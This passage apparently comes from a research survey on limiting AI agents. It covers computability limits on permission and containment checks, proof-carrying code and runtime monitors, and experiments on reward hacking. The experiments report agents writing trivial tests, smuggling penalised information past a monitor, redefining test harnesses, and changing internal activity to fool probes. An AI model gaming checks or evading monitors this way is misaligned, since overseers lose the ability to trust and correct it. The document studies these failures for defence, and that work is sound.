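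Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to make the theory more realistic. One is to ignore reversals that reduce the true reward by less than a chosen threshold. The other is to weight each reversal by the probability that training will encounter it, which requires assumptions about how training moves through the policy set. Those probabilities can change as agents improve, since a stronger optimiser may reach policies that a weaker one almost never finds. Probabilities estimated with the weaker agent could then be far too low, even if the reward and the list of permitted actions stayed the same.

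## Limits from the theory of computation

A limit on an agent's actions is useful only if the developer knows which actions it still allows. This is hard to know when some actions change what the agent may do next, for example by passing on an access right. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *decidable* if a single program can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Whether a restricted system is safe is decidable under some restrictions and undecidable under others, and a small change in the rules can determine which.

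### Permissions that change

Suppose the billing agent is allowed to create helper programs and share files with them. The developer wants to know whether any series of such steps could let the agent write to the payroll folder. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) turned this into a mathematical problem. Its model is a table with a row for each *subject* (a user or a running program) and a column for each *object* (a file or a subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read or own. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a list of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

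A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell of the table that lacked it. Owners can always share their own files, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak.

No program can answer that question for every permission system. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

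Harrison and colleagues show that a table of permissions can imitate any computer. They use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows fixed rules that depend on its current state. The imitation works like this:

- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
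- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is reading that cell, they also record the machine's state.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol and gives the new state to a neighbouring subject.
- When the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates another subject.

At most one command applies at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always tell whether a right can leak would therefore solve the halting problem. The same difficulty arises within a single permission system, because one fixed set of commands can imitate a machine that runs any program.

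Whether a right can leak becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command can then create a subject or enter a right, but not both, so new subjects start with no rights to tell them apart. If a leak is possible, some sequence of commands of limited length produces it, and a program can try every sequence up to that length. The original proof assumes that deletions never matter. This is wrong because deleting a right and entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak under the original definition. Tripunitara and Li (2013) found this error in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* and gave a corrected proof, so the result stands.

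Harrison and colleagues did not think systems this limited were realistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Matt Bishop's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of his textbook *Computer Security*, describes a more useful restriction from the same year, a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which the time needed to decide security grows in proportion to the system's size. Their *take-grant model* represents subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. Under its four fixed rules, a subject with the "take" right over another point can copy that point's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to that point. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights.

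| Permission system | Possible changes | Deciding whether a right can leak |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any list of operations in one command | No program can do it for every case |
| No creation | Any list of operations except creation | Possible, but probably takes exponential time in the worst case |
| One operation per command | Creating or granting, but not both at once | Possible, but probably takes exponential time if the commands can vary |
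| Take-grant | Four fixed rules, including creation | Takes time proportional to the system's size |

The take-grant model is easy to analyse because its rules are fixed, but the analysis often shows that a right can leak. If a take or grant arrow joins two cooperating subjects in either direction, each can eventually obtain any right the other has. Because the model is decidable, a developer can check for leaks before the agent starts. A result showing that a right cannot leak covers every sequence of commands, including those that only a very capable agent would find, so it stays true as agents improve, provided the table and rules describe the real system.

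### Stopping a run in progress

A developer who cannot predict every run can still watch each one and stop it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that see an agent's steps as they happen and can halt the agent before a forbidden step. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that each run obeys or breaks regardless of other runs, and any violation can be identified after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later ones.

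For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that the billing agent must never send a network message after reading customer records. The monitor only has to store whether the agent has read any. If it has, the monitor halts the agent when it next tries to send a message.

The monitor can't enforce the rule that the agent must eventually release its lock on the customer database. However long the agent has kept the lock, it might still release the lock at the next step, so no finite record proves a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never complies. The developer could replace the rule with a deadline of 100 steps, which is a safety property. But if the monitor halts the agent at the deadline, the database is still locked, and some other program has to unlock it.

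A monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare several runs, such as the earlier rule that a patch must not depend on which customer reported the bug. To enforce even a safety property, it must be able to observe the relevant step and prevent it.

### Rice's theorem and the containment dispute

Rice's theorem (1953) covers the parts of a program's behaviour other than its permissions. If a property depends on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a program can check whether any given program is under 100 lines long, but no program can decide for every program whether it ever gives a wrong charge.

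The proof uses the halting problem again. For any program *T*, we can write a second program that runs *T* and then deletes all the invoices. The second program deletes the invoices only if *T* finishes. A general test for programs that delete invoices would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same construction, with harm to humans in place of deleted invoices. They assume that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person, could run any program on any input and perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no procedure can contain such a system, which would mean blocking its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allowing them otherwise. They consider restricting the system to programs that existing methods can verify, but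 argue that it could not then help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

The journal version (2021) drew press attention and a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers do not need a test that works for all programs, because they check particular programs and can write those programs to be easier to check. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER also argues that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

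That last suggestion is harder to apply to coding agents, which write and run new programs as part of their work. But the theorem only rules out predicting every program's behaviour, and a developer may not need to predict it. A monitor can block the command that deletes the invoices if *T* ever finishes, without predicting beforehand whether it will. This works only if the monitor can recognise the harmful step when it arrives, which is much more plausible for a delete command than for harm to humans in general.

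The theorem also leaves room for a checker that never allows a harmful action but sometimes blocks a harmless one, because Alfonseca and colleagues require containment to allow every harmless action. A checker that blocks everything is sound but useless, and many checkers are possible between that one and the one the theorem rules out.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose restricting the design of AI systems. They assume developers already have a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They ask whether an AI system always satisfies this function.

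One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If every input is *L* bits long, a program could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. The question is therefore decidable, but answering it this way would be hopelessly slow, since a prompt of 100 characters at eight bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

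Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs as they appear. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that every returned output passes, although the replacement may be of little use.

The guarantee weakens when an agent calls the model in a loop. Each call finishes, but the loop may run forever, and a judge of single outputs doesn't assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also limit the final states to roughly 32 so that human specialists can examine each one.

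Even for programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some input will make the program delete the invoices. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and deletes the invoices if *T* has finished by then. It halts on every input, but whether any input makes it delete the invoices depends on whether *T* ever finishes, which is undecidable in general. A fixed limit on the total number of steps makes the question decidable. A program that stops after a million steps can read only a limited part of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

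Even then, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned. The check may take far too long, the system may fail it, and the check's value depends on a judge function that nobody yet knows how to write.

### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, single-author preprint, June 2026) argues that this restriction does not go far enough. It accepts that a program can check one fixed, finite system, but objects that this does not extend to every finite system an agent might become, because no program can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures (Trakhtenbrot's theorem). However, that theorem allows structures of unlimited size. If the developer fixes the maximum memory, the list of possible systems is finite, though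 far too long to check one by one.

The preprint's main argument concerns an agent that rewrites its own code. Let *P* be a desirable property, and suppose a fixed rule turns each version of the agent into the next. Theorem 7 states that, under certain conditions, no program can decide for every version whether the next version has *P* exactly when the current one does. The proof validly treats this preservation of status as a property in its own right and applies Rice's theorem to it.

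Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no program can decide whether the next version will have *P*, even if the current version is known to have it. This does not follow from the theorem. In the preprint's own example, *P* means giving an answer to every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers only the input 0. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore tell immediately that the next version lacks *P*. The undecidable question is whether the current version has *P*, and the stronger conclusion assumes that this is already known.

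A different example supports the weaker claim that some self-modifications are unpredictable in general, even when the starting version is known to be good. In this example, the current version answers 0 to input *n* if *T* finishes within *n* steps and 1 otherwise, so it answers every input. The next version searches those answers and replies only once it finds a 0. It will reply only if *T* eventually finishes, so whether it replies cannot be predicted in general.

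The preprint also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. It later weakens this claim by granting that Theorem 7 may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of changes. For example, an agent could keep revising how it searches for bugs while all its outputs pass through a filter that it cannot alter. Its behaviour would keep changing, but every version would satisfy the filter. Whether a capable agent could get around the filter would then depend on how well developers have protected the filter.

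Another argument in the preprint is that a weak checker misses whatever its vocabulary cannot express. This is correct and easy to prove for a checker that only observes outputs on a fixed set of inputs. An agent could pass every billing test for 2026 and then adopt a version that overcharges customers in 2027 but behaves identically on those tests, so the tests would not detect the change.

Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a checker can also read code or a proof. One line of algebra shows that *n* + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, and a program can verify that line without trying any numbers. The argument is therefore a serious objection to relying on tests, but not to all automatic checking.

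### Accepting only what comes with a proof

A checker can avoid having to decide whether any given program is safe by requiring the program's author to supply a proof. In George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the developer publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside the `billing` folder", and the rules of reasoning that a proof may use. The author submits a program with a formal proof that it complies with the policy. The checker works out from the code what the proof must establish, verifies each step, and runs the program only if the proof is complete.

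Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. If someone alters the program after writing the proof, the proof will fail the check unless it also shows that the altered program complies. The check therefore works even if the author is untrustworthy or more capable than the checker.

This also answers an argument about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. A small proof checker can stay the same while the agent changes, and the agent has to submit a new proof to run a new version of itself.

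The checker rejects some good programs, and no improvement to it can entirely prevent this. Suppose every program that never deletes an invoice had a proof that it never does. Anyone could then decide whether a given program ever deletes one by running it while also trying every possible proof in order of length. Either the program would delete an invoice or a valid proof would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some compliant programs must have no proof.

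Other programs have proofs that nobody can find. A program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and delete the invoices if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but the checker has to reject it until someone proves the conjecture.

Few people need to run that program, and authors can often rewrite more ordinary ones so that they can be checked. Suppose the billing agent writes a program that names each file after a customer. The program stays inside the folder as long as no customer's name contains characters that point elsewhere, but nothing in the code rules out such names. If the agent adds a line that rejects them, it becomes straightforward to prove that the program stays inside the folder.

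Harrison and colleagues draw an encouraging comparison with programming languages. No program can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, meaning that some sentence has two possible structures. But any grammar that passes the LR(k) test is unambiguous. The test also rejects some unambiguous grammars, which matters little to language designers because most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Harrison and colleagues looked for a similarly useful class of permission systems and did not find one.

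A more capable agent should have fewer good programs rejected, since it can find proofs that a weaker agent would miss. If the checker is sound, the extra ability doesn't help the agent prove anything false. But it may help the agent find harmful programs that comply with a badly written policy.

### Information in permitted actions

A policy that restricts which actions a program may take can also fail to restrict what those actions reveal. Butler Lampson described this *confinement problem* in 1973. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) summarises his example, in which a customer gives confidential data to a service program that has to send its owner a bill. The program is allowed to send the bill, and the owner is not allowed to see the data, but if the amount billed depends on the data, the owner can learn something about the data from the bill.

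A program's bill would pass a check of its sender, recipient and format even if the amount leaked data. To detect the leak, the checker would have to compare what the program charges for different data, which a monitor of single runs cannot do. The customer could instead calculate the bill and let the program's owner accept or reject it, but many systems cannot be separated this cleanly. Lampson suspected that complete confinement might be impossible even in moderately complicated systems, and recommended reducing the amount of information that can escape. Schroeder de Witt argues that when the communicating programs are capable agents, limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm it can cause.

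## Training experiments that narrow what an agent learns

A proof checker tests an agent's output without changing how the agent is trained. Developers can also change the training to give the agent less incentive to learn behaviour that nobody can judge. Researchers have tried shortening the time horizon over which an agent is rewarded, and penalising it for moving away from behaviour people already trust. Only experiments can show whether this works, because the theorems describe the policies an agent could follow, not the ones it will learn.

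### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with everything that follows it. At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r(i) + expected value of [ r(i+1) + r(i+2) + … + r(T) ],

where later rewards may count for less. This is how agents learn to plan, and also how an agent can learn to take an early step that makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, call this *multi-step reward hacking*: the score depends on at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone.

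Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the later rewards from the objective. An agent trained only on immediate reward would have no reason to prepare for anything, so an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give the approval without observing what the action leads to.

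Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. It earns up to 0.1 for valid tests and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the code passes. It earns 0.6 in total if it writes thorough tests and its code passes half of them, but 1.1 if it writes easy tests and its code passes them all, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to prefer easy tests, or to prefer thorough ones unless the overseer's approval rewards thoroughness.

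Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about a causal influence diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something it is rewarded for. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they run only through the state the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

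The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. The theorem also describes what the objective rewards and does not guarantee how the agent will behave. A one-step agent could stumble on the first half of a hack because that half happens to be rewarded on its own, and then be in a position to carry out the second half. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but they could not prove that a shorter horizon always leads to less exploitation. They give a small task in which an agent planning one step ahead earns 91 and an agent planning two steps ahead earns −91.

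MONA does not have to limit an agent to copying people. If the approval for an action equals the future reward an expert could expect to earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward.

### Three tasks with a built-in hack

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks where they knew the hack beforehand. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the code. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed. The team trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

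With ordinary training, the agents learned to write correct but very simple tests. Their training reward rose, while their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. Because the model already solved such problems well, the team had to make room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They suspect this affected how the agents explored.

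The second task used the same model with five seeds. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A rewarded decision scored 1 point and any other scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

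The ordinarily trained agents exceeded the 0.4 limit, even though the monitor's penalties fell below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The MONA agents also avoided penalties and reached roughly the limit. The penalised information had returned in the ordinary agents' summaries in a form the monitor did not penalise. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed the same.

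This is a clear case of displacement, and a developer would have seen no sign of it in the monitor's record. Both methods received identical rewards in the two language-model tasks. They differed only in whether training passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

The third task takes place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, after which the camera detects the box and ends the episode. But each box is worth 1 point, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The experiment used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state exactly, so there was little training noise. Agents that optimised one step ahead with good approval pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera.

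Here the team also varied the quality of the approval by adding random noise. Agents needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was noisier, though even with large noise, some horizon still gave good results without hacking. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

In another test, the team started with a neural-network agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, as well as keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

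### Where the approval comes from

Those results depend on an overseer who does not look at outcomes. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used its final score as the approval. Training no longer rewarded the agent for coordinating with its own later steps, but the agent could raise its approval by coordinating with the frozen copy. It soon learned to pass on the nationality again, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on that information.

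The paper lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to one that is no different from ordinary training:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The main experiments used approval of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
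3. The overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. Traders might notice a hack, correctly predict a high score and never mention that the score is undeserved.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result. This rules out hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent gains if it can nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly.
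5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This rules out only those hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward just as ordinary training would.

Further down the list, the agent can learn better strategies that the overseer would not have thought of, but also worse ones that the overseer would not have noticed. The order is based on argument. The frozen-copy experiment shows the fourth kind of failure, but Farquhar and colleagues left the rest of the range for others to measure.

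*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) provides an early check of the grid-task results, using the original team's released data. In those data, the ordinarily trained agent hacked at a rate of 91.5% and behaved as intended at a rate of 7.7%, while the MONA agent with exact approval hacked at 0.0% and behaved as intended at 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents at full scale, so these figures confirm what the original runs found but do not add a second set of runs. Farquhar and colleagues also report that one of their three ordinary neural-network agents never learned to hack, so hacking is not certain even in this tiny world.

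Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and Heath used the difference as the approval. The best resulting agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly with a single seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. The pilot does show that an agent can be harmless only because its approver was too poor to teach it anything, so anyone evaluating a restriction also needs to measure useful behaviour.

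### How large a step can be

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In the programming task, the agent could hard-code the expected test answers in its second step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that a step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself.

Long steps may be acceptable for a weak agent. If a coding agent can produce only a few working lines at a time, one step could be a whole reply. A stronger agent could use the same reply to write a program that reads a database, alters the tests and hides the change. A hack that would have taken the weak agent several steps now takes one, so shortening the horizon to a single step no longer prevents it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the limit on step size to become a strong constraint for systems far more capable than people,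 and they don't know how small the steps would have to be.

Developers can also lengthen the horizon, so that training counts rewards a few steps ahead and relies on approval after that. In the grid task, this improved performance but made hacking more likely. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, hacking was harder, so longer horizons were safe. A developer who doesn't know what the hacks are can't use that result to choose a horizon and can only guess conservatively.

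Short steps and strict approval also rule out good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant. For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, whose mistakes they thought could be detected and were easy enough to fix.

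### Penalising distance from trusted behaviour

A softer restriction leaves every action available but penalizes the agent for departing from a trusted *base policy*. Chatbot developers commonly add such a penalty when training from human feedback. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model's response probabilities with those of the base policy.

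Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that comparing action probabilities is the wrong approach for agents. In their example, a policy controls the insulin of a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the discounted visit counts of states and actions described earlier, scaled to add up to 1.

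They also replace the strict standard of unhackability with a more practical one, under which a proxy is acceptable if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys under ordinary driving. But an agent controlling some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

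The guarantee comes from splitting the proxy into a useful part and an error. Express both rewards in standard deviations above their averages under the base policy. Then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error,

where the error averages zero under the base policy. A new policy visits different states, so its average error may be large, but it cannot exceed √χ². Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) is the sum of μ_new²/μ_base over all states and actions, minus 1, and μ stands for the occupancy measure. Rearranging gives

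gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the new policy spends 10% of its time in a group of unusual states where the base policy spent 1%. If nothing else changes, χ² is about 0.82, and the proxy must rise by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. At 50%, χ² is about 24 and the proxy must rise by nearly 3 standard deviations. KL divergence grows 11-fold between these two cases, while χ² grows 30-fold, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² for discouraging rare states. If the new policy visits a state that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

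They tested penalties in five settings. In the chatbot setting, a small model of human preferences served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
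|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than its base policy. Comparing action probabilities prevented the worst results but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings. The χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 85% of the gain over the base policy that training on the true reward gave in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic setting. The chatbot gives a single response, so it makes no difference there whether the penalty compares states or action probabilities, and the small gain comes from using χ².

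These results use the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward would have less need of a proxy. The theory recommends a weight, but calculating it requires *r*, which also depends on the true reward. Somewhat reassuringly, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the penalties on action probabilities.

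Some tasks may have no good penalty weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward in four small grid worlds, and tests whether any weight on a χ² penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. When the policies randomised their actions in one common way, such a weight existed for all ten seeds in one world and for none in the other three. With another way of randomising, such a weight existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four worlds. A penalty on distance from the base policy does not distinguish useful departures from harmful ones. If the best policy is as far from the base as the hack is, and scores lower on the proxy, any weight strong enough to reject the hack will also reject the best policy.

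Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to make better use of the correlation. Their agent trains against the worst reward function that still has correlation *r* with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar to that of Laidlaw and colleagues, but with rewards in standard deviations, its weight is √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²). The two weights are close when *r* is 0.9 (0.48 against 0.44), but for a poor proxy with *r* at 0.3, the new weight is more than three times as large. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results in all their environments, which is partly to be expected because their method optimises the worst case. They also found higher average rewards across a large range of correlations.

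Too strong a KL penalty slows learning, so developers sometimes update the reference model that the penalty is measured against. *GARDO* (2025) does this for image generators. Without a KL penalty, the generator's training score rose, but its images did poorly on measures of quality and diversity that were not used in training. *GARDO* mainly penalises images whose scores are uncertain, and it periodically updates the reference model. The generator then learned as fast as it did without a penalty, with less reward hacking. But each update moves the reference model further from the behaviour that people originally trusted, so a developer using this method on an agent would need some reason to trust the new reference model too.

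### Training against a monitor

MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes only one response, so developers need another way to discourage it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied such a case with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model solved programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let its answer redefine the function that ran the tests. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3. Training already included a KL penalty, but the model learned to use the loophole in every run without a monitor. Each condition had ten seeds.

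The researchers then subtracted reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model acting as a judge. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. The researchers also simulated monitors by taking the right answer and adding random errors. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors did at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had scored at least as high in tests before training.

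If a monitor makes random errors, the accuracy it needs depends on how often the model's honest attempts are correct. Let *a* be the monitor's accuracy and *p* the chance that an honest attempt is correct, and let the penalty for a flag be 3. The average reward is 3.5 − 3a for a hack and 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a) for an honest attempt. With *a* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.35, these come to 0.8 and 1.25, the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Honest attempts get the higher reward whenever *a* is greater than 1 − p/2. The monitor must therefore be more than 82.5% accurate if the model solves 35% of the problems, and more than 75% accurate if it solves half.

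Another of their results fits this. When they mixed in easier problems, raising the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs in which the model hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems changed little. Choosing tasks an agent can already do fairly often is therefore another way to restrict what it learns, but it excludes some of the hard problems developers most want help with.

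Real monitors make errors that the model can learn to exploit. When trained against the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe missed more. When it was trained against the judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%. Such features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they explain a small part of the evasion. In three runs where the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge based on a similar model would therefore have missed many of the same hacks.

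Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the incentive to deceive the monitor. With the strongest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them stopped the model from altering its internal activity to avoid the probe, but it still learned the hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, improved versions of both monitors cut this behaviour by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task that rewarded detail, an improved judge cut invented facts by 86 points, while an improved probe cut them by only 9. No method in the study eliminated hacking without reducing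 performance.

Farquhar and colleagues liken training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. The experiments with Qwen3-4B support this analogy for monitors with consistent blind spots. They also suggest that a monitor without such blind spots could be useful even if it made many random mistakes. However, nobody has shown how to build one without already knowing the answers.

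Giving the model good values beforehand has not solved the problem either. *"It's Just a Small Weapon"* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to have a particular character, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could hack. The character training did not prevent hacking on new tasks, where the tests contradicted the instructions and the model could pass only by cheating.

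### What a small constructed task can settle

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the hack before training began, so they could see things that a developer would probably miss. The loan agent's record with its monitor was almost perfect, and the team discovered the problem only because they knew the highest score an honest agent could get and which detail to change. One such case is enough to refute the general claim that an agent which stops triggering a monitor has stopped the behaviour, but it does not show how often agents elsewhere continue a behaviour without triggering the monitor.

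The successes are harder to carry over to new settings. Farquhar and colleagues placed a boundary between steps exactly where it separated the two halves of the hack, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose penalty weights using a reward that designers normally cannot see. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before reinforcement learning starts, when hacking will begin. For one loophole like the one Wong and colleagues used, it takes 1,024 answers to each problem from the original model and counts how many hack and how many are correct. But someone has to write the rule that recognises a hack, so the method applies only to loopholes that people have already identified.

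The models are also small or old, and Wong and colleagues warn that larger ones may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. Training a larger model on the same tasks would test part of that concern. In the grid worlds, though, it would not test whether a restriction still holds when an agent discovers new actions, because the possible moves are fixed. A more capable agent on a 4-by-4 grid can still only push boxes, while a coding agent can write a new tool and use it in the next step.

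## Tests of outputs that a program can verify

When a coding agent writes a tool, a program can examine the tool's text before anyone runs it. Developers can therefore accept only outputs in a form that a program can check, and send back the rest. This works regardless of how the agent was trained. A grammar checks only the form of an output, a test suite runs the output on a sample of inputs, and a proof checker can cover every input. Any of these can reject a good output or accept a bad one, and a low rate of one mistake is not evidence of a low rate of the other.

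### Valid form, unchecked content

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each potential next token a probability. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a second program works out which tokens could still lead to a text that fits a fixed grammar and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the next token is chosen using them. If the grammar describes a form with a customer number, a month and an amount, every finished output is such a form.

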